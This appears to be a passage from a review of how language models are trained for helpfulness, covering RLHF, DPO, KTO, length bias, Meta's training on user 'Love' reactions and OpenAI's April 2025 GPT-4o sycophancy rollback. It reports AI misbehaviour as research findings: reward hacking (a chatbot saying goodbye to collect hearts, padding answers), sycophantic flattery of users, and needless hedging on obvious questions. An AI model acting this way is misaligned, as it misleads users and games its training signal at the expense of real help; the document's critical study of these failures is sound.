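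Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt carefully chosen to help it follow instructions. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

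These win rates measure how well the method produces responses that raters prefer, since raters both supplied the training data and judged the results. Raters who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Reward models trained on data from some groups of raters predicted the choices of a group left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups in their training data.

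It is harder to extend the result from raters to users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who reads only the prompt may misread what its author wanted, and that raters couldn't see the context in which a customer would use the response. They also stopped asking raters whether a response was potentially harmful, because answering took too much speculation about how people would use the text.

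### Anthropic's assistant

Bai and colleagues made raters more like users by having them write their own requests. Crowdworkers chatted with the model about any text-based task, and at each turn they chose the more helpful and honest of two replies and continued the conversation from it. The researchers selected workers for the quality of their writing and the range of their conversations, and did not filter them on agreement. These raters knew what they had meant by their questions, but they were still doing paid work and did not have to act on the advice.

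The team collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. In about 44,000 separate comparisons, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The team trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters and then optimised policies with PPO. They used a KL penalty so small (a weight of 0.001) that they thought it might be unnecessary.

Their main addition was to keep collecting comparisons as the policies improved. When a reward model is trained on an early model's responses, few of its training examples are as good as what a better policy writes. The researchers therefore had crowdworkers compare responses from new policies roughly every week, and retrained the reward model with the new comparisons. To check that this helped, they trained two policies on equally large datasets, one with only early comparisons and one with a mix of early and later ones. Crowdworkers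 clearly preferred the second policy. However, the later comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model matched the rater's choice on 74% of the earliest kind of pair and 67% of the latest kind.

Crowdworkers also preferred the assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not represent performance on real tasks. Bai and colleagues agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The two agreement rates cover different prompts and compare different people, so they don't isolate the effect of guidelines, but they fit the view that guidelines and screening make judgements more consistent, though not necessarily correct.

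### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF with PPO needs several models in memory, has to generate text throughout training, and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one. The total is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it directly for a language model. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

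$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Now put the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and write $s(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which is how much a response's log-probability has risen since the start. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss gives

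$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss depends only on the probabilities of fixed text, so ordinary differentiation works. The policy now serves as its own reward model, and a response's implied reward is $\beta\, s(y)$.

We can check this on the vague and specific answers from earlier. With a reward of 1 for the specific answer and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy raised the specific answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.65 and lowered the vague one's from 0.8 to 0.35. The implied rewards are $0.5\log(0.65/0.2) \approx 0.59$ and $0.5\log(0.35/0.8) \approx -0.41$. The gap between them is 1, which matches the difference between the original rewards. If raters choose the specific answer 73% of the time, DPO with enough comparisons produces the same policy.

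Each DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes harder when the implied rewards are in the wrong order. The researchers found that the model could degenerate without that weighting. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two implied rewards, training can reduce it while both responses become less likely. If both start at 1%, and the chosen one falls to 0.8% while the rejected one falls to 0.2%, the loss improves, and the lost probability goes to responses that no rater has compared.

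In their experiments, which used models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did as well or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO is exactly equivalent to RLHF only at the ideal solution. PPO scores fresh responses from the current policy, while DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of response pairs. Bai and colleagues measured a gain from fresh comparisons, which suggests that this difference can matter, though they compared datasets and not loss functions.

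### Learning from good and bad labels

People rarely compare two answers in ordinary life, but they often call a single answer good or bad. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, needs only such labels. If $s$ is the response's log-ratio, as in DPO, the loss on that response is

$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(s - z_0))\big] & \text{if the label is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - s))\big] & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

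The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which equals the average of $s$ over the policy's own responses. A good response therefore counts as a gain only to the extent that training has raised its probability more than that of the model's typical response. Sampling enough responses to compute $z_0$ would be slow, so the researchers estimate it by pairing each prompt with a response to another prompt in the same batch.

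The KTO loss takes its assumptions about people from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. Each further step from that point matters less to them, and losses weigh more than equal gains (2.25 times as much for the median participant in one set of experiments). KTO applies this to text. It assumes that a rater judges a response against what the model usually produces, with a sensitivity that levels off for very good and very bad responses. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ allow for loss aversion.

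The results support some of these assumptions more than others. Removing the reference point lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5 to 49.5. Replacing the S-shaped curve with one that doesn't level off for losses lowered it to 42.5. Loss aversion is off by default, since both weights are 1. When the numbers of good and bad examples differed, the researchers generally got the best results by giving the good ones 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. So the curve is useful for training, but its success is weak evidence about how people judge text. Ethayarajh and colleagues think a function fitted to monetary gambles is almost certainly wrong for the perceived quality of writing.

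### When the choice of loss matters

The clearest difference between DPO and KTO is in how they treat labels that contradict what the model has already learned. The table gives the strength of the push on a single example when the model currently disagrees with the label, has no view, or agrees with it. (The gap is in units of implied reward, measured between the two responses for DPO and from the reference point for KTO. Both columns leave out a common factor of $\beta$.)

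| Model's current position | Gap | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagrees with the label | −5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Strongly agrees with the label | +5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DPO gives the most weight to the examples that the model gets most wrong, while KTO gives them almost none. This helps KTO when those examples are mislabelled, but it also means that KTO fails to learn examples that are correct but difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for noisy data or data originally collected as good and bad labels.

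They also prove that DPO and KTO can handle contradictory choices differently. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the specific answer, which the reference model gives only 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal DPO policy gives it 36% of the time, so it still gives the less popular answer more often. With equal weights, the optimal KTO policy always gives the specific answer. The researchers see this as an advantage of KTO. But the 36% comes from the KL-penalised objective, and RLHF with an accurate reward model would produce the same figure. Always giving the majority's choice is also less attractive if the other 40% have different needs.

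The results depend on the model and the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. This is crude because a rejected response may be acceptable. KTO still matched or beat DPO on models with one to 30 billion parameters, although the difference was not significant for one of the two model families. In one test, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on a public set of conversations and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

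| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| DPO | 60.0% |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1% |

The margins of error are about ±3.7 points, so the advantage over DPO is modest. The last row is more striking because that model was trained on 72% less data than the other KTO model, and none of it was paired.

Results also depend on whether the model first undergoes supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers skipped that step, DPO produced models that rambled and invented whole conversations, whereas KTO kept responses at about their usual length. KTO's results were less consistent with later settings for newer models. Skipping fine-tuning made little difference to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, but it cut a small Qwen model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 32.4 to 20.4.

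A cruder comparison suggests that the reward model sometimes matters less than expected. The team ran a simplified, offline version of PPO that gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. All these tests used models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so they don't establish which loss works best for those systems. Developers can also combine methods. Tülu 3's training used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

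### Raters and reward models favour the look of a good answer

Models trained with any of these losses learn the raters' mistakes too, and researchers on both 2022 projects noticed some. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. Links look like evidence, and few workers clicked on them.

Their reward models had a similar weakness. In one test pair, the question is how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is a fluent explanation with the wrong numbers. It gives 270 electors and at least 250 votes to win, when there are 538 electors and a candidate needs 270 votes. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent reply. The researchers wrote that reply themselves, and its difference from the model-generated text the reward models had learned from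 may explain part of the failure.

InstructGPT hedged too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the density of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because they told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model then learned to score hedging highly even where the answer was obvious.

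Length is the best-documented case. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on Anthropic's data and found a strong tendency for longer responses to score higher. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and Xu, 2023) found in three settings that most of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer responses. Training models on a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought over supervised fine-tuning. This casts doubt on the evaluations as well as the rewards, because if a model can do well on an evaluation by writing more, the evaluation may favor length just as the raters do.

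Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, perhaps because it seems to show more effort. The Bradley–Terry loss turns this bias into a score advantage of $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$ for the longer answer. The advantage is small for one pair, but the reward model can learn it as a general rule, and policy training then favors longer answers across all prompts.

Some of the preference for length is deserved, since a worked solution is longer than a bare answer and often more useful, and this makes the bias hard to measure. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.37, 0.27 and 0.30 in tests of reward models whose training was meant to remove length bias. (A value of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that longer responses always score higher.) The researchers applied a correction based on a probe, a simple model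 that reads a property such as length from a network's internal activity. The correction raised the first correlation to 0.44 and left the other two statistically unchanged. In the 0.30 case, the researchers interpret the probe as having detected that the reward model had become too harsh on long answers. Such a model could still score longer responses higher if those in the test were also better, so a developer can't tell from a raw correlation how much bias is left.

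### Correcting for length

One way to correct for length is to estimate how much it adds to the reward and subtract that amount. Many corrections assume that reward rises linearly with length, which is implausible because going from 50 words to 150 often adds something useful and going from 800 to 900 seldom does. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore uses a small model to fit a curve. The researchers tested the corrected rewards in best-of-n sampling, where a model writes several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and in choosing the preferred responses for DPO. Results improved on several benchmarks, and the chosen responses were closer in length to the rejected ones than with other methods. A fitted curve can still remove too much if longer answers in the data deserved some of their extra reward.

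Length-controlled evaluation makes a similar correction to the test. An evaluator fits a statistical model that predicts which of two systems' answers a judge will prefer, with the difference in length as one input, then calculates the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose a system wins 60% of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41, and the fitted model attributes 0.25 of this to its longer answers. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%. Ethayarajh and colleagues report a length-controlled score for KTO. The correction reduces the advantage of padding on a leaderboard, but it doesn't change which answers the reward model scores highly during training. It also doesn't correct for other surface features, such as dead links and a confident tone.

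The loss itself can also favour longer responses. DPO's implied reward is a sum over tokens, so small changes per token add up over a long response. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 400-token response gains 4 and a 100-token response gains 1, before multiplying by $\beta$. A length-normalised loss divides each sum by the number of tokens, so both responses gain 0.01. The family of losses that Ethayarajh and colleagues define allows such a factor.

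Normalising for length removes the advantage that the arithmetic gives longer answers, but not any preference for length in the raters' choices. Singhal and Xu tried a wide range of remedies and concluded that the reward models were the main source of the problem, because they picked up length biases in the preference data so easily. If they are right, the most direct remedy is better comparisons, such as pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better. Instructions to raters help less than one might hope. Ouyang and colleagues' guidelines for their final evaluations explicitly counted long, rambling answers as unhelpful, but the models they evaluated still gave long, hedging replies to simple questions.

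### Whether a rater's state changes the labels

Raters' taste for long answers may be fairly stable, but their judgement could also vary with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress at work, or reading a lot of distressing material, may change which responses raters prefer. They expect raters in these conditions to favour immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation, and to be less fond of responses that move quickly to practical advice.

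Their argument for why this would not average out is simple. Let $p_0$ be the normal probability that a rater prefers the validating response, $f$ the share of labels that raters produce in a changed state, and $\delta$ the change in probability that the state causes. The overall probability is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of labels come from raters in such a state and $\delta$ is 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the 53% estimate more precise but does not correct the shift. In the Bradley–Terry model, the shift adds about 0.12 to the score gap, which policy optimisation may then amplify.

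Shared working conditions would make the problem harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements in a group is 0.1, they provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. Raters under the same strain might also agree with one another, and their labels would then pass the usual agreement checks.

All these numbers are illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a method for testing it, but includes no data from raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite documented psychological strain among content moderators and workers who label harmful material, but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank ordinary responses.

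The proposed audit tests finished models for traces of the bias. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and requests on the border between emotional support and refusal. An auditor samples at least five responses to each prompt and measures features such as how soon validation appears and how much there is relative to practical advice. A general preference for warmth should produce earlier and more validation on all kinds of prompt, whereas the proposed bias should do so mainly on the distressing ones.

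Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three successive versions of the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and report no results yet. The pilot tests the measurements, and they state that it can't show whether raters' states caused any difference they find. Tülu 3 is also an odd choice for studying tired human raters, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for its newly generated DPO comparisons. Testing the hypothesis itself would require records of individual raters' choices and working conditions, which companies keep private, or an experiment that compares the same kind of rating under neutral and stressful conditions.

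## Helpfulness as what users signal in the product

Unlike InstructGPT's raters, who judged answers to other people's requests, users have a stake in the answers they get. They also react to those answers inside the product, so a developer could learn from their reactions instead. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), working at Meta, argue for this approach in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* because raters who follow a company's guidelines express preferences that researchers have defined, while users with their own goals and circumstances often want something else. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) add that the labelling budget limits the number of paid ratings, whereas users' reactions grow in number with use and cover new kinds of request as people bring them.

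Recommendation systems have long learned from clicks, views and likes in this way. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed the approach, and they call a user's reaction a practical proxy for satisfaction.

### What the signals could measure

Users give some signals deliberately and leave others behind just by using the product.

| Signal | What it could measure | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
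| Thumbs up or down | Whether the answer seemed good on reading | Whether the answer agreed with the user |
| Heart or other emoji | Warmth or gratitude | Whether the conversation was ending |
| Choice between two answers shown side by side | Which answer the user prefers at a glance | Length and tone |
| The user's next message | Whether the answer missed something, and what | Whether the user was right |
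| Return the next day or week | Whether the product is worth coming back to | Habit, attachment, a lack of alternatives |

Users rarely react to messages deliberately. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, so a reward based on hearts reflects the people who press them and the conversations in which they do so. Return visits can be counted for every user, but they aren't tied to a particular answer. Someone who comes back on Tuesday may have read forty answers on Monday, and Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals like this are much harder to model. Users may also have no reason to return once the assistant has solved their problem.

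Most of these signals record whether users approved at the time. Return visits could reflect how earlier advice turned out, but people also come back for other reasons.

### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues chose the heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, because it was clearly positive, common enough to use and correlated with retention. They counted new users as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They used logistic regression to relate retention to users' first-day feedback, controlling for factors such as how many prompts each user had sent.

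A rise of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. For the same rise in the thumbs-up ratio, the odds of retention were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if 40% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds means that about 42% do.

The regression is weak evidence that hearts measure benefit. People who already like the chatbot may both press more hearts and come back more often. Ten percentage points is also a very large change, because only 0.1% of messages get a heart on average. And the regression relates hearts to retention, which is itself only a proxy for benefit.

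The reward model, P[Love], is a classifier built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. It reads up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the response, and outputs a probability $p$ that the response will get a heart. With $\ell = 1$ for a response that got one and $\ell = 0$ for any other, the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Love}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell \log p + (1-\ell)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

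A million messages drawn at random would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had a heart. This oversampling inflates the predicted probabilities, but it shouldn't change which responses score highest.

The labels come from unrelated conversations rather than from pairs of answers to the same prompt. To measure how much accuracy is lost without pairs, the researchers took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one random response from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting the raters' choices than one trained on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

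Given one message with a heart and one without, P[Love] scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. The team also computed its average score for ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. Meta had already measured changes in how often users gave hearts through A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with those changes. But the classifier was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

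They then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with three reward models. One predicted raters' judgements of helpfulness, one detected unsafe responses, and the third was P[Love]. Each scored responses to its own set of prompts, and a KL penalty limited how far the model could drift. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight on Love to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

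| Version | Weight on Love | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to about 1,100 with one version and 1,280 with the other. The smaller gain has a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 19%. The true intervals are probably wider, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though the test assigned versions by user and one user can send many prompts.

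Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. A difference of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and a difference of 0.07 means they would prefer it to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. These preference rates are the reward model's estimates, since the paper reports average scores and not new ratings. Even so, the paper's claim that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" fits the moderate version much better than the aggressive one, which produced the 28% rise.

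### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and companionship. Responses in general became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version also said goodbye and wished them a fantastic day, and it said goodbye again when they typed more gibberish.

Users tend to press the heart at the end of a conversation that went well, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The classifier learned to associate farewells with hearts, which led the policy to learn to say goodbye. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user said they were having a bad day, the baseline ended by asking what was on their mind, while the response that P[Love]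 scored higher ended with a list of support resources.

P[Love]'s average score on the fixed prompts rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and both figures lie within the confidence intervals for the real gains in hearts. So the classifier still predicted hearts reasonably well after the policy had trained against it. The proxy failed because hearts stopped being a reliable sign of good answers, and a more accurate classifier of the same kind would not fix that.

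Han and colleagues respond that developers have to balance the weights. They saw no repetitive goodbyes in the moderate version and found that trying several weights was enough to limit the problem. But the moderate version already said "bye" at nearly three times the baseline rate, so the lower weight reduced the overuse without eliminating it. They call a complete remedy an open problem.

Their more promising proposal is to count the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high. In the experiment, each reward model had separate prompts, so it seems no helpfulness score counted against a pointless goodbye on the Love prompts. Under this proposal, the chatbot could still say goodbye to somebody who was leaving, but it would get no Love reward for saying it to somebody who had just arrived.

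### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025, and the model became very sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

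The most detailed official explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards that measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

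OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company thinks each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally.

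As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.25 to the flattering answer's score. Engineers who test each change separately will find the honest answer still ahead by 0.15. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.10.

Other accounts put more of the blame on feedback. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote without any such hedge that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's own review also blamed too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the thumbs reward and keeps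 the other changes, so outsiders can't say how much of the effect the reward caused.

User preferences had also shaped GPT-4o before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a blog repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained on their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. Some employees warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

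### Why the tests missed it

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts before any user sees it. In the A/B tests, users seemed to like the new version. But these tests counted thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so users who enjoy flattery will raise the test results as well as the thumbs reward. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, the company's published guide to model behaviour, discouraged it.

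Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Engineers had narrowed many candidates to a handful. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, in contrast, says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

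The rollback was only partial. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

### What happened to the promised checks

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. In its first statement, it had also promised to revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

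Some evidence suggests that OpenAI acted on these promises. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, the company claimed in its *GPT-5 system card* to have made significant advances in minimising sycophancy. It had scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. That October, the *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* added tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and compared the August model with an updated one. OpenAI also told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

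These steps show that OpenAI began to measure the problem and train against it, which is less than it promised. Its promise to hold back a model when expert testers have doubts, even if users like it, is the hardest to verify, because outsiders can see published test scores but rarely learn about the argument before a release. The details of the April release became public only because it failed and employees talked to reporters.

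OpenAI still faced pressure to release what users like. Many people found GPT-5 cold, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In a memo that December, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the article that Low reposted. Altman reportedly thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

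### Time spent and return visits

Developers who learn from user behaviour face the suspicion that they are training for engagement, as social media companies did. OpenAI addressed this in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). It wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful to them.

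Later reporting suggests that return visits mattered more than that. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The Wall Street Journal reported that internal dashboards had tracked GPT-4o's contribution to daily use, and that training on user signals had raised it substantially. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

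None of this contradicts what OpenAI wrote about time spent, because an assistant that people use for five minutes every day scores well on return visits and badly on time. The reports show that return visits influenced the choice of which version to release in April 2025, which favoured HH, but not that they served as a reward in training. Choosing a version this way is still a form of optimisation. If engineers produce many versions and release the one that brings the most people back, they select for whatever brings people back, including flattery.

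Han and colleagues at Meta want to go further, and name retention, engagement and trust as measures that future versions of their method could train on directly. Their research paper does not set product policy, but they treat return visits as evidence of satisfaction, much as OpenAI does.

The argument for using return visits as a measure is that people don't keep coming back to a useless tool, and that a pleasant first impression affects a thumbs-up more than a visit next month. The main argument against it is that people also return out of attachment or compulsion. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still using GPT-4o every day shortly before OpenAI retired it in February 2026. One of them wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o made them feel it. This person counts as a success by return rate, but their friends might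 disagree, and we can't tell from the return rate who is right.

OpenAI had some reason to be cautious about heavy use. In a month-long study it ran with MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so this doesn't show that the use harmed them, but developers still can't treat frequent use as proof of benefit.

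### Learning from what users write back

Developers can often learn what was good or bad in an answer from the user's next message, but not from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating or a return visit. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort such messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
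| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Users sent messages trying again with feedback about 21 times as often as they sent praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, these feedback messages made up 83% of what users wrote. They averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests, and users typically asked for something specific in them, such as more detail.

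The researchers turn each of these follow-ups into a training pair. Suppose a user asks for a plan to cut their energy bill, gets general tips, and replies that they wanted figures. The model receives its earlier answer together with the complaint and writes a revised answer with figures. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. The researchers then train the model on these pairs with DPO, using the conversation before the complaint as the prompt. The only addition is a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences that a language model writes from their past conversations. The policy and the reference model both receive it with the prompt, so the model learns to give figures straight away to a user whose persona suggests they want them.

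For the many requests that draw no complaint, the model writes 64 responses, and a reward model that also reads the persona scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair. This variant relies much less on the user's words, since a reward model's prediction about the person replaces anything they wrote about the answer.

The reward-based variant, trained from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, after correction for length, and beat all the alternatives the researchers tried. Training on revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, that experiment used simulated users. The researchers took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems and generated comments that pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. The result shows that a model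 can learn from a hint about where it went wrong if the hint is right.

In the conversational data, users' complaints may also not match the answers they are paired with. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages and had the Llama model write new assistant turns around them. The users had complained about ChatGPT's answers and never saw the Llama answers that the training pairs treat as rejected. For example, a complaint about missing figures may not apply to a Llama answer that already had some. A developer training on its own product's conversations wouldn't have this problem.

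What users write can also suggest different tastes from the hearts they press. When Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, it classed 84.5% as preferring a serious, professional tone and 4.9% as preferring a casual, humorous one. At Meta, by contrast, training on hearts made the chatbot bubblier. This is a reason to doubt that the few users who press hearts represent those who don't, though the two findings don't contradict each other, because the products attract different people for different purposes.

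A model that learns from users' replies can still become sycophantic, because users sometimes object to correct answers. If a user insists that 91 is prime and the model revises its answer to agree, the training pair teaches it the error. Jin and colleagues discard any revision that scores below the original answer under a reward model that takes the user's persona as input. They do this partly to guard against harmful follow-ups, and they find that such filtering is essential with noisy data. But the filter will catch the mistake about 91 only if the reward model scores the correct answer above the one that agrees with the user.

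## Helpfulness as meeting written criteria

Users' reactions are a poor guide to the quality of an answer when the user is wrong, for example when a user insists that 91 is prime. A developer can instead write criteria for a good answer in advance and grade answers against them. Flattery then doesn't raise an answer's grade unless the criteria reward it.

Experts can also write criteria for things that users wouldn't notice. A patient may be pleased with a reassuring answer about chest pain that never says when to call an ambulance, but a doctor can require this information.

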